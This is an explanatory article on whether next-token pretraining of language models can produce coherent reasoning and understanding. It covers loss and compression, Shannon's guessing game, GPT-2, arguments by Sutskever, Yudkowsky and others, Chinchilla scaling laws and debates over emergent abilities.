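# Can predicting web text at scale produce coherent reasoning, and is that understanding?

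## What is next-token pretraining, and what is in dispute?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model predicts what comes next in existing text, trillions of times. Developers don't write grammar, history or methods of proof into the program. If the model learns any of these, it is because they improve its predictions. People have argued since 2019 about whether such a simple exercise can produce writing and reasoning as coherent as a person's, and whether that would count as understanding.

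### Tokens, probabilities and the training loop

The model receives text as tokens, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as roughly chunks of words. The usual method of making tokens starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur most often, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu et al., *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

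The model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

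Adjustable numbers called weights determine what the function computes. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Training sets the weights through a loop that McGoldrick (2026) writes out in a few lines of code in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*. At each position in a document, the model is given the tokens so far, and the weights are adjusted slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely after that beginning. Because the correct answer is already in the text, no human has to label anything, and developers can train on as much text as they can collect and pay to process.

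Loss measures how well the predictions are going. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that really came next, and take minus the logarithm of it. The loss is the average:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(token | all tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Take the sentence "The kettle began to boil." with its first word given, and suppose a model assigns these probabilities (invented here to keep the arithmetic easy):

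| Next token | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 1/1024 | 10 |
| began | 1/32 | 5 |
| to | 1/2 | 1 |
| boil | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 |

The surprises add up to 20 bits over five tokens, so the loss is 4 bits per token. Researchers often instead quote perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 16, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

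A model that could see only the words "began to" before "boil" would have to spread its probability over hundreds of verbs. If it gave "boil" 1/1024, the average loss would rise from 4 bits to 5.6. The lower loss comes from some connection between kettles and boiling, but the loss doesn't show what kind. It could be a tally of which words appear together, or something closer to knowing what a kettle does.

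Low loss also means good compression. A suitable code can store each token in about as many bits as its surprise, so if two people run the same model, one could send the other the rest of the kettle sentence in about 20 bits. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki wants rival companies to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but describes only the raw pretrained model, before the later training that teaches it to solve science problems or act as a helpful assistant.

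A base model has only been pretrained. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. A post-trained assistant is a base model that has been trained further to answer questions. This further training uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and those that score well become more likely.

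Many arguments about "next-token prediction" move from base models to assistants without distinguishing the two. McGoldrick objects that the phrase fairly describes how a base model behaves but misdescribes the assistants that people use.

### How much text

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens. It excludes pages that require a login, including a lot of social media. Much of the archive is duplicates, page markup and other material that developers filter out because they would rather not train on it. FineWeb, an English corpus filtered from Common Crawl, still holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Developers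 then add computer code, digitized books and other curated sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI pretrained the larger of its two newest models on 33 trillion tokens.

A person who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 70 years, would read about 3 billion words, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Reading FineWeb would take roughly 4,500 such lifetimes, and reading DeepSeek's training text would take about 8,000.

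These quantities matter to the dispute because, with so much text, it is very hard to be sure that a given question, or a close variant of it, was missing from the training data. Models also learn quite differently from children, who learn to talk and reason from at most a tiny fraction of this many words.

### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT-2

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each miss, the player was told the right letter. In one typical run, the player got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Misses were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

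In a second version, the player kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of the 102 symbols, 79 needed only one guess. The list of guess numbers contains exactly as much information as the passage, because an identical twin of the player, making the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the numbers alone. Most of the numbers are ones, so the list takes little space to store. This sets an upper limit on the entropy of English, the surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Shannon showed that if qᵢ is the share of letters the player finds on guess i, the entropy per letter is at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ and at least Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

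When Shannon's player could see the previous 100 letters, the lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Letter frequencies alone leave 4.03 bits of uncertainty, pair frequencies leave 3.32, and triple frequencies leave about 3.1. A reader's familiarity with words, idioms and subject matter accounts for the drop from about three bits to about one. The estimate is rough because it rests on a hundred samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and because the lower bound strictly holds only for an ideal predictor, which Shannon's player was not.

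For decades afterwards, the standard way for a machine to play this game was to count. An n-gram model takes the last few words, finds where they occurred in its training text, and predicts the next word from how often each word followed them. The method breaks down as the context gets longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, some ten billion times the number of tokens in DeepSeek's training text, so most of them never appear in it. The model falls back on two or three words of context, and its predictions no longer reflect anything earlier in the text. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that such models can store larger and larger chunks of their training text and still fail to close a bracket or a quotation mark.

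Their scores were still respectable. Matt Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, cites a 1996 statistical model that reached 1.22 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range. Mahoney thought it had become unclear whether the problem was solved, because the human benchmark was vague.

The scores also mislead because coherence accounts for very little of the loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that picking "he" or "she" at random for a character called Janelle, a mistake no reader could miss, raises a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with always getting it right. Saying that someone is alive and ten sentences later that they are dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. These are an essayist's estimates rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a contradiction usually depends on one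 or two tokens among hundreds. Two models with almost the same loss could therefore differ in whether their stories are coherent.

GPT-2 made this a serious question. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described this neural network as "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. The best-known sample starts from two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story for nine short paragraphs in the style of a news report. An evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez appears in the third paragraph and returns in the last, with the same name and much the same job, to say that only DNA could settle the animals' ancestry. But GPT-2 also called the unicorns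 "four-horned" one sentence after naming them for their distinctive horn, and Radford and colleagues had picked this sample as the best of ten.

OpenAI itself reported "coherence over a page or more of text", but also repetition, abrupt changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable.

GPT-2 also did better than earlier models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages where a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to get it. It lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 and predicted the right word 63% of the time, compared with more than 95% for people. Radford and colleagues had trained three smaller versions on the same text, differing only in size, and the smallest had a perplexity of 35.

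### Three questions that get run together

The size comparison raises the question of whether larger pretraining runs, with more weights, text and computation, are enough to remove incoherence, or whether some kinds remain until developers do something else. The evidence on this question is a trend across models. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from size, but a predicted loss does not identify which contradictions will disappear, for the reason Janelle's pronouns illustrate.

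Coherent output does not settle whether a model is doing more than retrieval, which here means producing an answer by finding or recalling text that already states it. A model could be coherent because it recites, or it could ramble while working out new cases for itself. The evidence has to come from comparing outputs with the training text. Radford and colleagues did an early check for runs of eight tokens that standard test sets shared with GPT-2's training data. The average overlap was 3.2%, lower than the 5.9% that the test sets shared with their own official training sets, and it helped the scores a little. They also found that GPT-2 often answered "who" questions about a document by picking out some name from it. Much of the later dispute concerns behavior like this, which is not recitation of the training text but does not much resemble reading either.

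Whether a model understands is also disputed, and the answer depends partly on facts about models and partly on what "understanding" should mean. Two people could therefore agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree. One might accept that a model writes coherently and solves new problems but deny that it understands, perhaps because its words have no connection with the things they refer to. The other might hold that understanding is nothing more than reliable performance on new problems, so no further question remains.

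### What "coherent" covers

The word "coherent" can mean different things. The unicorn report was impressive for its coherence within a passage, meaning that the names, facts and argument at the end mostly agreed with those at the beginning. Pretraining directly trains this kind of coherence, because the model predicts later sentences with the earlier ones as input, though each contradiction adds very little to the training loss.

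Coherence over a long task is harder to get from next-token prediction. Someone who writes a large program or investigates a question over several days has to keep hundreds of steps directed at one goal. GPT-2 could not have done this, because it took in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or a couple of pages. The DeepSeek-V4 models take in a million, but fitting the text in is not enough. During pretraining, the preceding tokens always come from a real document, but a model in use continues its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the text it is continuing. The pretraining loss does not measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

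A model's answers can also be coherent or incoherent across different wordings of one question. GPT-2's most confident answers to a set of trivia questions include two about evolution. It gave Charles Darwin a probability of 83% when asked who wrote the book on the origin of species, but 46% when asked who proposed evolution in 1859 as the basis of biological development. A person who knew one answer would hardly hesitate to give the other. The training loss scores each document separately and has no term that compares answers across wordings. Any consistency therefore has to come from how the model has stored what it learned, which is why rephrased questions became a standard way to distinguish a remembered sentence from a fact the model can use.

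## Why might predicting text well require understanding it?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to explain why better prediction should bring better understanding. He gave the example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). The novel has a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to announce who did it, and the next word is the murderer's name. A model that has worked through the clues will give that name a higher probability than a model that has only counted how often each name appears.

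Sutskever generalized from this case. What people write depends on events in the world and on their own thoughts, so he called text "a projection of the world" and concluded that a model that predicts it well has learned something about what produced it. In a talk at Stanford the same year, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called accurate prediction the way to "operationalize understanding", meaning to replace a vague word with something measurable.

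Predicting the culprit in one novel wouldn't prove much, because a model could do fairly well by picking the least suspicious character whom the author keeps mentioning, and its training text may include reviews that give away the ending. The argument depends on there being many novels with different conventions, most of which nobody has discussed online, so that each shortcut fails often enough to raise the loss. To lower the loss further, the model would then have to follow the clues. Most of the disagreement is about the separate questions of whether training would produce a model that does this and how much training it would take.

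### The argument in four steps

The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, wrote out the enthusiasts' argument to show where it might fail. It has four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data, without any new ideas.
2. It may fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A perfect text predictor would have a large share of all human abilities.
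4. Useful abilities arrive along the way, at levels of loss that someone can afford to reach.

Step one is empirical because it assumes that the scaling laws fitted to past training runs will hold for larger ones. Step two is partly a matter of principle, since a floor must exist if people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. But whether a particular kind of model can reach the floor, or will stay above it because some patterns are too hard for it, is also an empirical question, and nost saw little evidence either way.

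Step three concerns what is possible in principle. One example is a round table of leading economists, each with their own style, biases and new arguments. A model that can't work out what each of them would say will predict such text less well than it could. This establishes what a perfect predictor could do, but not how it would do it. A lookup table of unlimited size, listing every possible beginning of a text with the right probabilities for what comes next, would predict just as well. The case for anything like understanding therefore depends on models being too small to hold such a table, which would be impossibly large.

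nost accepted the first three steps and questioned the fourth. They are compatible with a world in which ten times more computation makes a model noticeably smarter, and with one in which it takes ten multiplied by itself a hundred times. In the second world, the abilities people care about might all lie in a last sliver of loss just above the entropy of text, too thin to measure.

The same worry appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues for the enthusiasts' side. Branwen admits there that the argument from prediction had long felt "too much like a magic trick". Theorists know several procedures that would solve any problem given unlimited computation, but nobody can run them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, persuaded Branwen because it picked up new tasks from a few examples in its input. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, told MIT's Poggio Lab that he "absolutely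 did not expect next-token prediction to solve general intelligence". Many researchers deny that it has. Even people who now think step four is true came to that view by seeing what models could do, not by deducing it from the other three steps.

nost predicted in 2021 that larger models would be useful but "banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. That forecast was wrong. By mid-2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* judged that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would get more done than a week with a full-time junior software developer. Models like this have also had a great deal of post-training, however, so their success doesn't establish that falling pretraining loss was enough by itself.

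### Prediction is compression

In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever also made the argument in terms of compression, which has an exact link to prediction. He said that to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

To turn a predictor into a code, take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. Divide the actual first token's stretch among the possible second tokens in the same way, and carry on to the end. A passage x finishes with a stretch of width q(x), the product of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies this stretch, and the receiver, who has the same model, reads off the passage. A suitable fraction always exists with

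code length < −log₂ q(x) + 2 bits

The sentence about the kettle in the previous section has a stretch of width 2⁻²⁰, so 21 bits are enough. The extra bits are added only once for the whole message, so in a long text the average number of bits per token is essentially the loss.

The conversion also works in reverse. If a receiver can decode every message without ambiguity, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as probabilities, so a better compressor is also a better predictor.

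Now let p(x) be the probability with which people really write passage x. The average of −log₂ q(x) over what they write is

Σ p(x) log₂ [1/p(x)] + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum is the entropy of text, which no model can change. The second is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Pretraining can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies with which people write things.

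Storing a passage in a model's weights helps compress the training text only if that passage or something similar turns up again. Suppose a sender and receiver start with identical untrained models and train them in the same way on each batch of text as it arrives. The sender can then transmit the entire training text without sending the weights. The number of bits needed is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before the models train on it, so memorizing a batch can save bits only on later ones. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3's training covered only about half of one pass through its data, so apart from duplicates the model rarely trained on the same passage twice.

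Sutskever's early evidence for this view came from a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favorable, even though nobody had labeled the reviews. A reviewer's opinion affects the words that come later, so tracking it improves the predictions. The example is modest because counting words like "great" and "broken" would achieve much of the same result.

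### Why a rule should beat a table

Branwen's main example is addition. The web contains many sums, and an easy first way for a model to lower its loss on them is to memorize the most common ones. Branwen guesses in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a network can store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space a general method would take up.

But the table soon gets too big. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, and ten billion of two numbers below 100,000, which is more than six entries for every weight in GPT-2. The rule for addition taught in school needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and an instruction to work from right to left. It also works for sums that aren't in the training text, which a table can't answer. With enough varied examples, the rule achieves a lower loss in less space. Branwen expects training to switch the model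 from the table to the rule, possibly suddenly, and expects the same to happen with logic and cause and effect.

This assumes that the network can represent the rule, and that training can reach it by small adjustments that each lower the loss. It also assumes that no partial solution is good enough. A model could achieve much of the possible reduction in loss by always getting the last digit and the approximate size of the answer right, without being able to add.

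In the comments on the 2021 essay, nost suggested another possibility, "compressed memorization". A blogger called janus had reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, and 50% of the time after ten worked examples. With no examples but the request laid out like documentation for the programming language Python, it was right 76% of the time, although the layout added no information about how to sort. nost's explanation was that GPT-3 was more or less averaging over a blurred store of many programming tutorials with short lists in them, rather than following a sorting procedure. English grammar, which the model got right in almost any context, seemed to nost to be a real rule that the model used to compress everything else.

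The scores fit both that account and the possibility, which janus had left open, that the model can sort but often fails to recognize when it should. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as from a search inside the model for circuits that sort.

### How little of the loss depends on reasoning

Suppose that one token in 10,000, or roughly one every 25 pages, calls for a deduction, as the murderer's name does. Without the deduction, the model divides its probability equally among eight suspects, so the right name gets 1/8 and costs 3 bits. With the deduction, the name gets a probability close to 1 and costs almost nothing. Averaged over all tokens, the saving is

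(1/10,000) × log₂ 8 = 0.0003 bits per token

GPT-2's loss was about 3.3 bits per token, and perfect deduction would have lowered it by less than 0.01%. A harder case makes little difference because loss grows only logarithmically as the probability given to the right name falls. If that probability had started at 1/1024, perfect deduction would have saved only 0.001 bits per token, or 0.03% of the loss.

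A model could save the same 0.0003 bits by raising the probability of one token in every hundred by about 2%, perhaps by getting slightly better at predicting brand names. The problem for step four is that we can't tell from the average loss whether the improvement came from deduction or from brand names. The saving itself is easy to achieve, since a slightly larger training run lowers the loss by more than that.

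*The Scaling Hypothesis* accepts that the amounts are tiny but is hopeful because of the order in which a model learns. Learning which letters are common takes the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Spelling takes it to 3 or 4, and knowing which words go together takes it below 3. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People reach about 0.7. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, the remaining errors need reasoning to fix, or as Branwen puts it, "the last bits are deepest". The figures are rounded and the stages overlap in practice. Both writers expect deduction to come late, but they disagree about whether anyone could afford to train for that long.

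A tiny average can still add up to a lot of training. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would include 3.3 billion of these one-in-10,000 cases. The weights also move more after a bad prediction than after a good one, so a name the model gave a probability of 1/8 has far more effect than a comma it was already sure of. nost thought training would therefore improve a model's weakest areas first. But many bad predictions are of tokens nobody could have guessed, like a new character's name. These move the weights too, and the effect of the deductions has to build up while that noise averages out. The 3.3 billion cases would also require many different deductions, some of which might come up only once.

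### What a perfect predictor would write

A perfect predictor matches how often people write things, including the many things they get wrong. A large part of the task, as nost pointed out, is working out which mistakes the current writer is likely to make and reproducing them where that writer would make them. For example, if a text starts with half a page of bad homework, the best prediction is that the homework will continue to be bad.

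A model can sometimes predict a mistake without working out the right answer. If a pupil who forgets to carry has to add 27 and 15, the model can predict "32" by following the pupil's faulty method. But the model could be given any pupil's work, so to predict well across a whole class it also needs the correct method.

The objection is therefore less about whether a model has an ability than whether the ability shows in its output. For example, GPT-3 seemed to translate French into English much better after seeing some sample translations, although nobody could learn French from a few dozen sentences. According to nost, janus looked at the failures without samples and found that in many of them GPT-3 had produced a line break or another French phrase, not a bad translation. Either could easily follow a French phrase on a web page. The samples helped mainly by making it clear that a translation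 was wanted. A base model's low scores can therefore understate its abilities.

A perfect predictor also would not be omniscient. After the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a base model's most likely continuations are an advertisement for a supplement or a remark that no cure exists, because that is what people write there. This would be true even if the model had worked out a cure from the medical literature. Starting with the title page of a medical textbook from 2050 wouldn't solve the problem. On today's web, such a page would come from a story or from somebody experimenting with a chatbot, so better prediction would make the model continue the story more faithfully. The model would also be limited in what it could work out, because several explanations may fit everything people have written on a subject, and a model in pretraining can't run an experiment to choose between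 them.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea that prediction must stop at the human level, and Sutskever disagreed. He suggested asking the model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Even if no such person exists, the model could extrapolate from real people. To predict people well, he argued, it must have understood the reality that makes them write what they write.

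New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a blog post, objects that this conflates the world with people's ideas about it. Text comes from those ideas, so a model of text can at best model the ideas, not the world itself. Sutskever had given a partial answer in the conversation with Huang, where he said that networks trained only on text place red closer to orange than to blue. People's ideas about color depend on what colors look like, so a network can learn some of this from enough text. The objection does hold for any fact that has never affected what someone wrote.

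### Predicting an expert can be harder than being one

Many facts affect what people write even when the writers don't understand them. AGI Friday borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI. Doctors seeing patients with a new disease have no idea how it works and simply record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict "fever" before reading it, more accurately than chance associations between symptoms allow, a model has to learn how the disease develops. It could learn this from thousands of such records even if none of the doctors ever had.

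*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues against the view that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers. It gives the example of a web page listing products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. The model sees 8633 first and has to find the factors, which is harder, and with very large primes it is so hard that Yudkowsky didn't expect any GPT model to manage it. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper copy down the number from their experiment, but the model has to predict that number without running anything.

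Yudkowsky also distinguishes predicting an error from being prone to it. An actress playing a forgetful man has to know what he would forget, but she doesn't have to be forgetful herself.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* goes further and calls it a mathematical truth that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. A commenter replied that this compares a task with a level of performance. The commenter argued that human brains also predict, and that predicting every signal from the eye would be as hard as predicting every word on the internet, but people can function without predicting nearly that well. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that imitating human text can't produce superhuman abilities.

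Yudkowsky is right on the narrower point that the training task keeps rewarding improvement well past the level of the people who wrote the text. But as another commenter objected, that is no reason to think that actual models, with limited size and data, get anywhere near such performance. A contest to predict lottery numbers would also reward superhuman ability, but all the entrants would do equally badly. The prime factors are similar, because such lists are rare and guessing at them adds almost nothing to a model's total loss. The doctors' records are a better example because their pattern is learnable and recurs often.

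*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question and then answers. A model that could predict a new answer the first time it appears would have to be able to do the physics. That seems correct if the model predicts the content of the answer and not just its tone. It also fits the point about the cure for Alzheimer's. A model can learn things that no author knew and use them wherever they help predict the text, but never state them, because no author would have.

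### The comparison with evolution

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, compared next-token prediction with evolution to argue that simple training can have complex results. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and nobody could guess from that rule alone that it would lead to eyes or mathematicians. Likewise, the simplicity of "minimize prediction error" puts no obvious limit on what a model may come to contain. Brown made this argument in *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, a public Pioneer Works debate with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, which The Decoder reported on in late 2025.

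In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes the process that shapes a mind from the thinking that mind does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working out a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander draws a closer parallel between AI training and childhood learning. Many neuroscientists think brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next. On that view, a child learns to add partly because addition predicts a teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this an oversimplification, but if it is even roughly right, the fact that a model was only trained to predict is no reason to deny that it does arithmetic.

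The comparison with evolution shows what is possible but is poor evidence of what is likely, since the rule that led to mathematicians has also left most living things as single cells. Evolution also selects against waste, because a brain uses energy that its owner has to find. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that language models have never gone through that selection for efficiency and can work in absurdly roundabout ways. Pretraining doesn't directly penalize a clumsy method that fits in the weights and predicts well. This is also a problem for the addition argument, which relies on pressure toward compact rules. The same paper distinguishes capability from intelligence, pointing out that calculators have long beaten people at arithmetic without anyone calling them intelligent.

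LeCun replied to Brown that the method works for text because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. No one can list everything that might happen next in a video, and LeCun said that twenty years of attempts to learn physics by predicting pixels had failed. He didn't dispute that language models have superhuman knowledge in the form of text, but he denied that it amounts to a grasp of the physical world. In April 2026 he was still telling audiences that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

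Brown had also offered more direct evidence, saying that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. People can test that claim, unlike the comparison with evolution.

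## Which abilities improve as pretraining is scaled up?

The first of the four steps in the argument from prediction to understanding has the most evidence. Loss keeps falling as developers add weights, text and computation, so regularly that they can forecast it before a training run starts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a single formula to the final losses of more than 400 models they had trained at DeepMind, which had from 70 million to over 16 billion weights.

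### The scaling law and its constants

The formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text, which Hoffmann and colleagues take to be the entropy of text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these extras shrink. Both are around 0.35, so halving either extra takes roughly seven times as many weights or tokens.

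To test its conclusions, the group trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Using constants that other researchers corrected in 2024, the formula predicts its loss as follows:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658

= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

The constants assume natural logarithms, so this is about 2.85 bits per token. Training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the text would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to 1.886. That is a 4% reduction in the total loss, but it removes more than half of the loss above E.

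The correction came from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart by measuring each point's position and converting its color into a loss. The original formula fitted these points badly, and its error margins were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to justify them. One of DeepMind's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. DeepMind's paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

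The original constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but DeepMind's two other methods pointed to about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants also give about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that this guidance is robust. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who want a model that is cheap to run deliberately train a smaller one on far more text.

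The correction also raised E from 1.69 to 1.82, which reduces Chinchilla's predicted distance from the floor from 0.23 to 0.16. Any claim about how much loss is left to remove is therefore uncertain, because nobody has measured E directly and a fault in a fitting program changed the estimate by almost a third. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that how researchers set up and fit the laws can significantly change their conclusions. The formula isn't settled either. In one set of runs, a variant in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models.

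### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Before Chinchilla, DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.000, 1.3% above Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Nobody could have calculated that gap from the formula, because it predicts an average over all kinds of text, and the tokens that depend on college chemistry, for example, are a tiny part of that average.

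Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which the connection seemed to break down completely. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a typical case, scores stayed at the level of guessing while training computation grew by several factors of ten, and then rose sharply. Some of their examples are:

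| Ability | Model | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
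| Adding 8-digit numbers, after extra training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Scaling can improve an ability even after scores have stayed flat across smaller models. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or its training task was the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design, and it scored above chance.

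Wei and colleagues noted that models trained on better text could need fewer weights than the table shows, and this soon happened. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is pⁿ. As the loss on these tokens falls, p rises smoothly, but pⁿ does not rise at an even pace:

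| Chance of each token being right (p) | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Whole 5-token answer right (p⁵) | Whole 20-token answer right (p²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

If an answer counts as correct only when all 20 of its tokens are right, a model's accuracy on each token can rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while it still gets almost no answers right. A much smaller rise, from 0.9 to 0.99, then takes its score from 12% to 82%. The improvement would look even more sudden on a test with a hundred questions, because a model with a success rate of 0.08% would usually score zero.

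Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of those claims relied on one of two scores, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark of 1 or 0. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

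The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledged, and p depends on the length of the problem. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right. With independent errors at the same rate per digit, it would have got about 70% of five-digit additions right, but it got only about 10%. The false assumption doesn't affect the main argument, which compares models of different sizes on the same problems.

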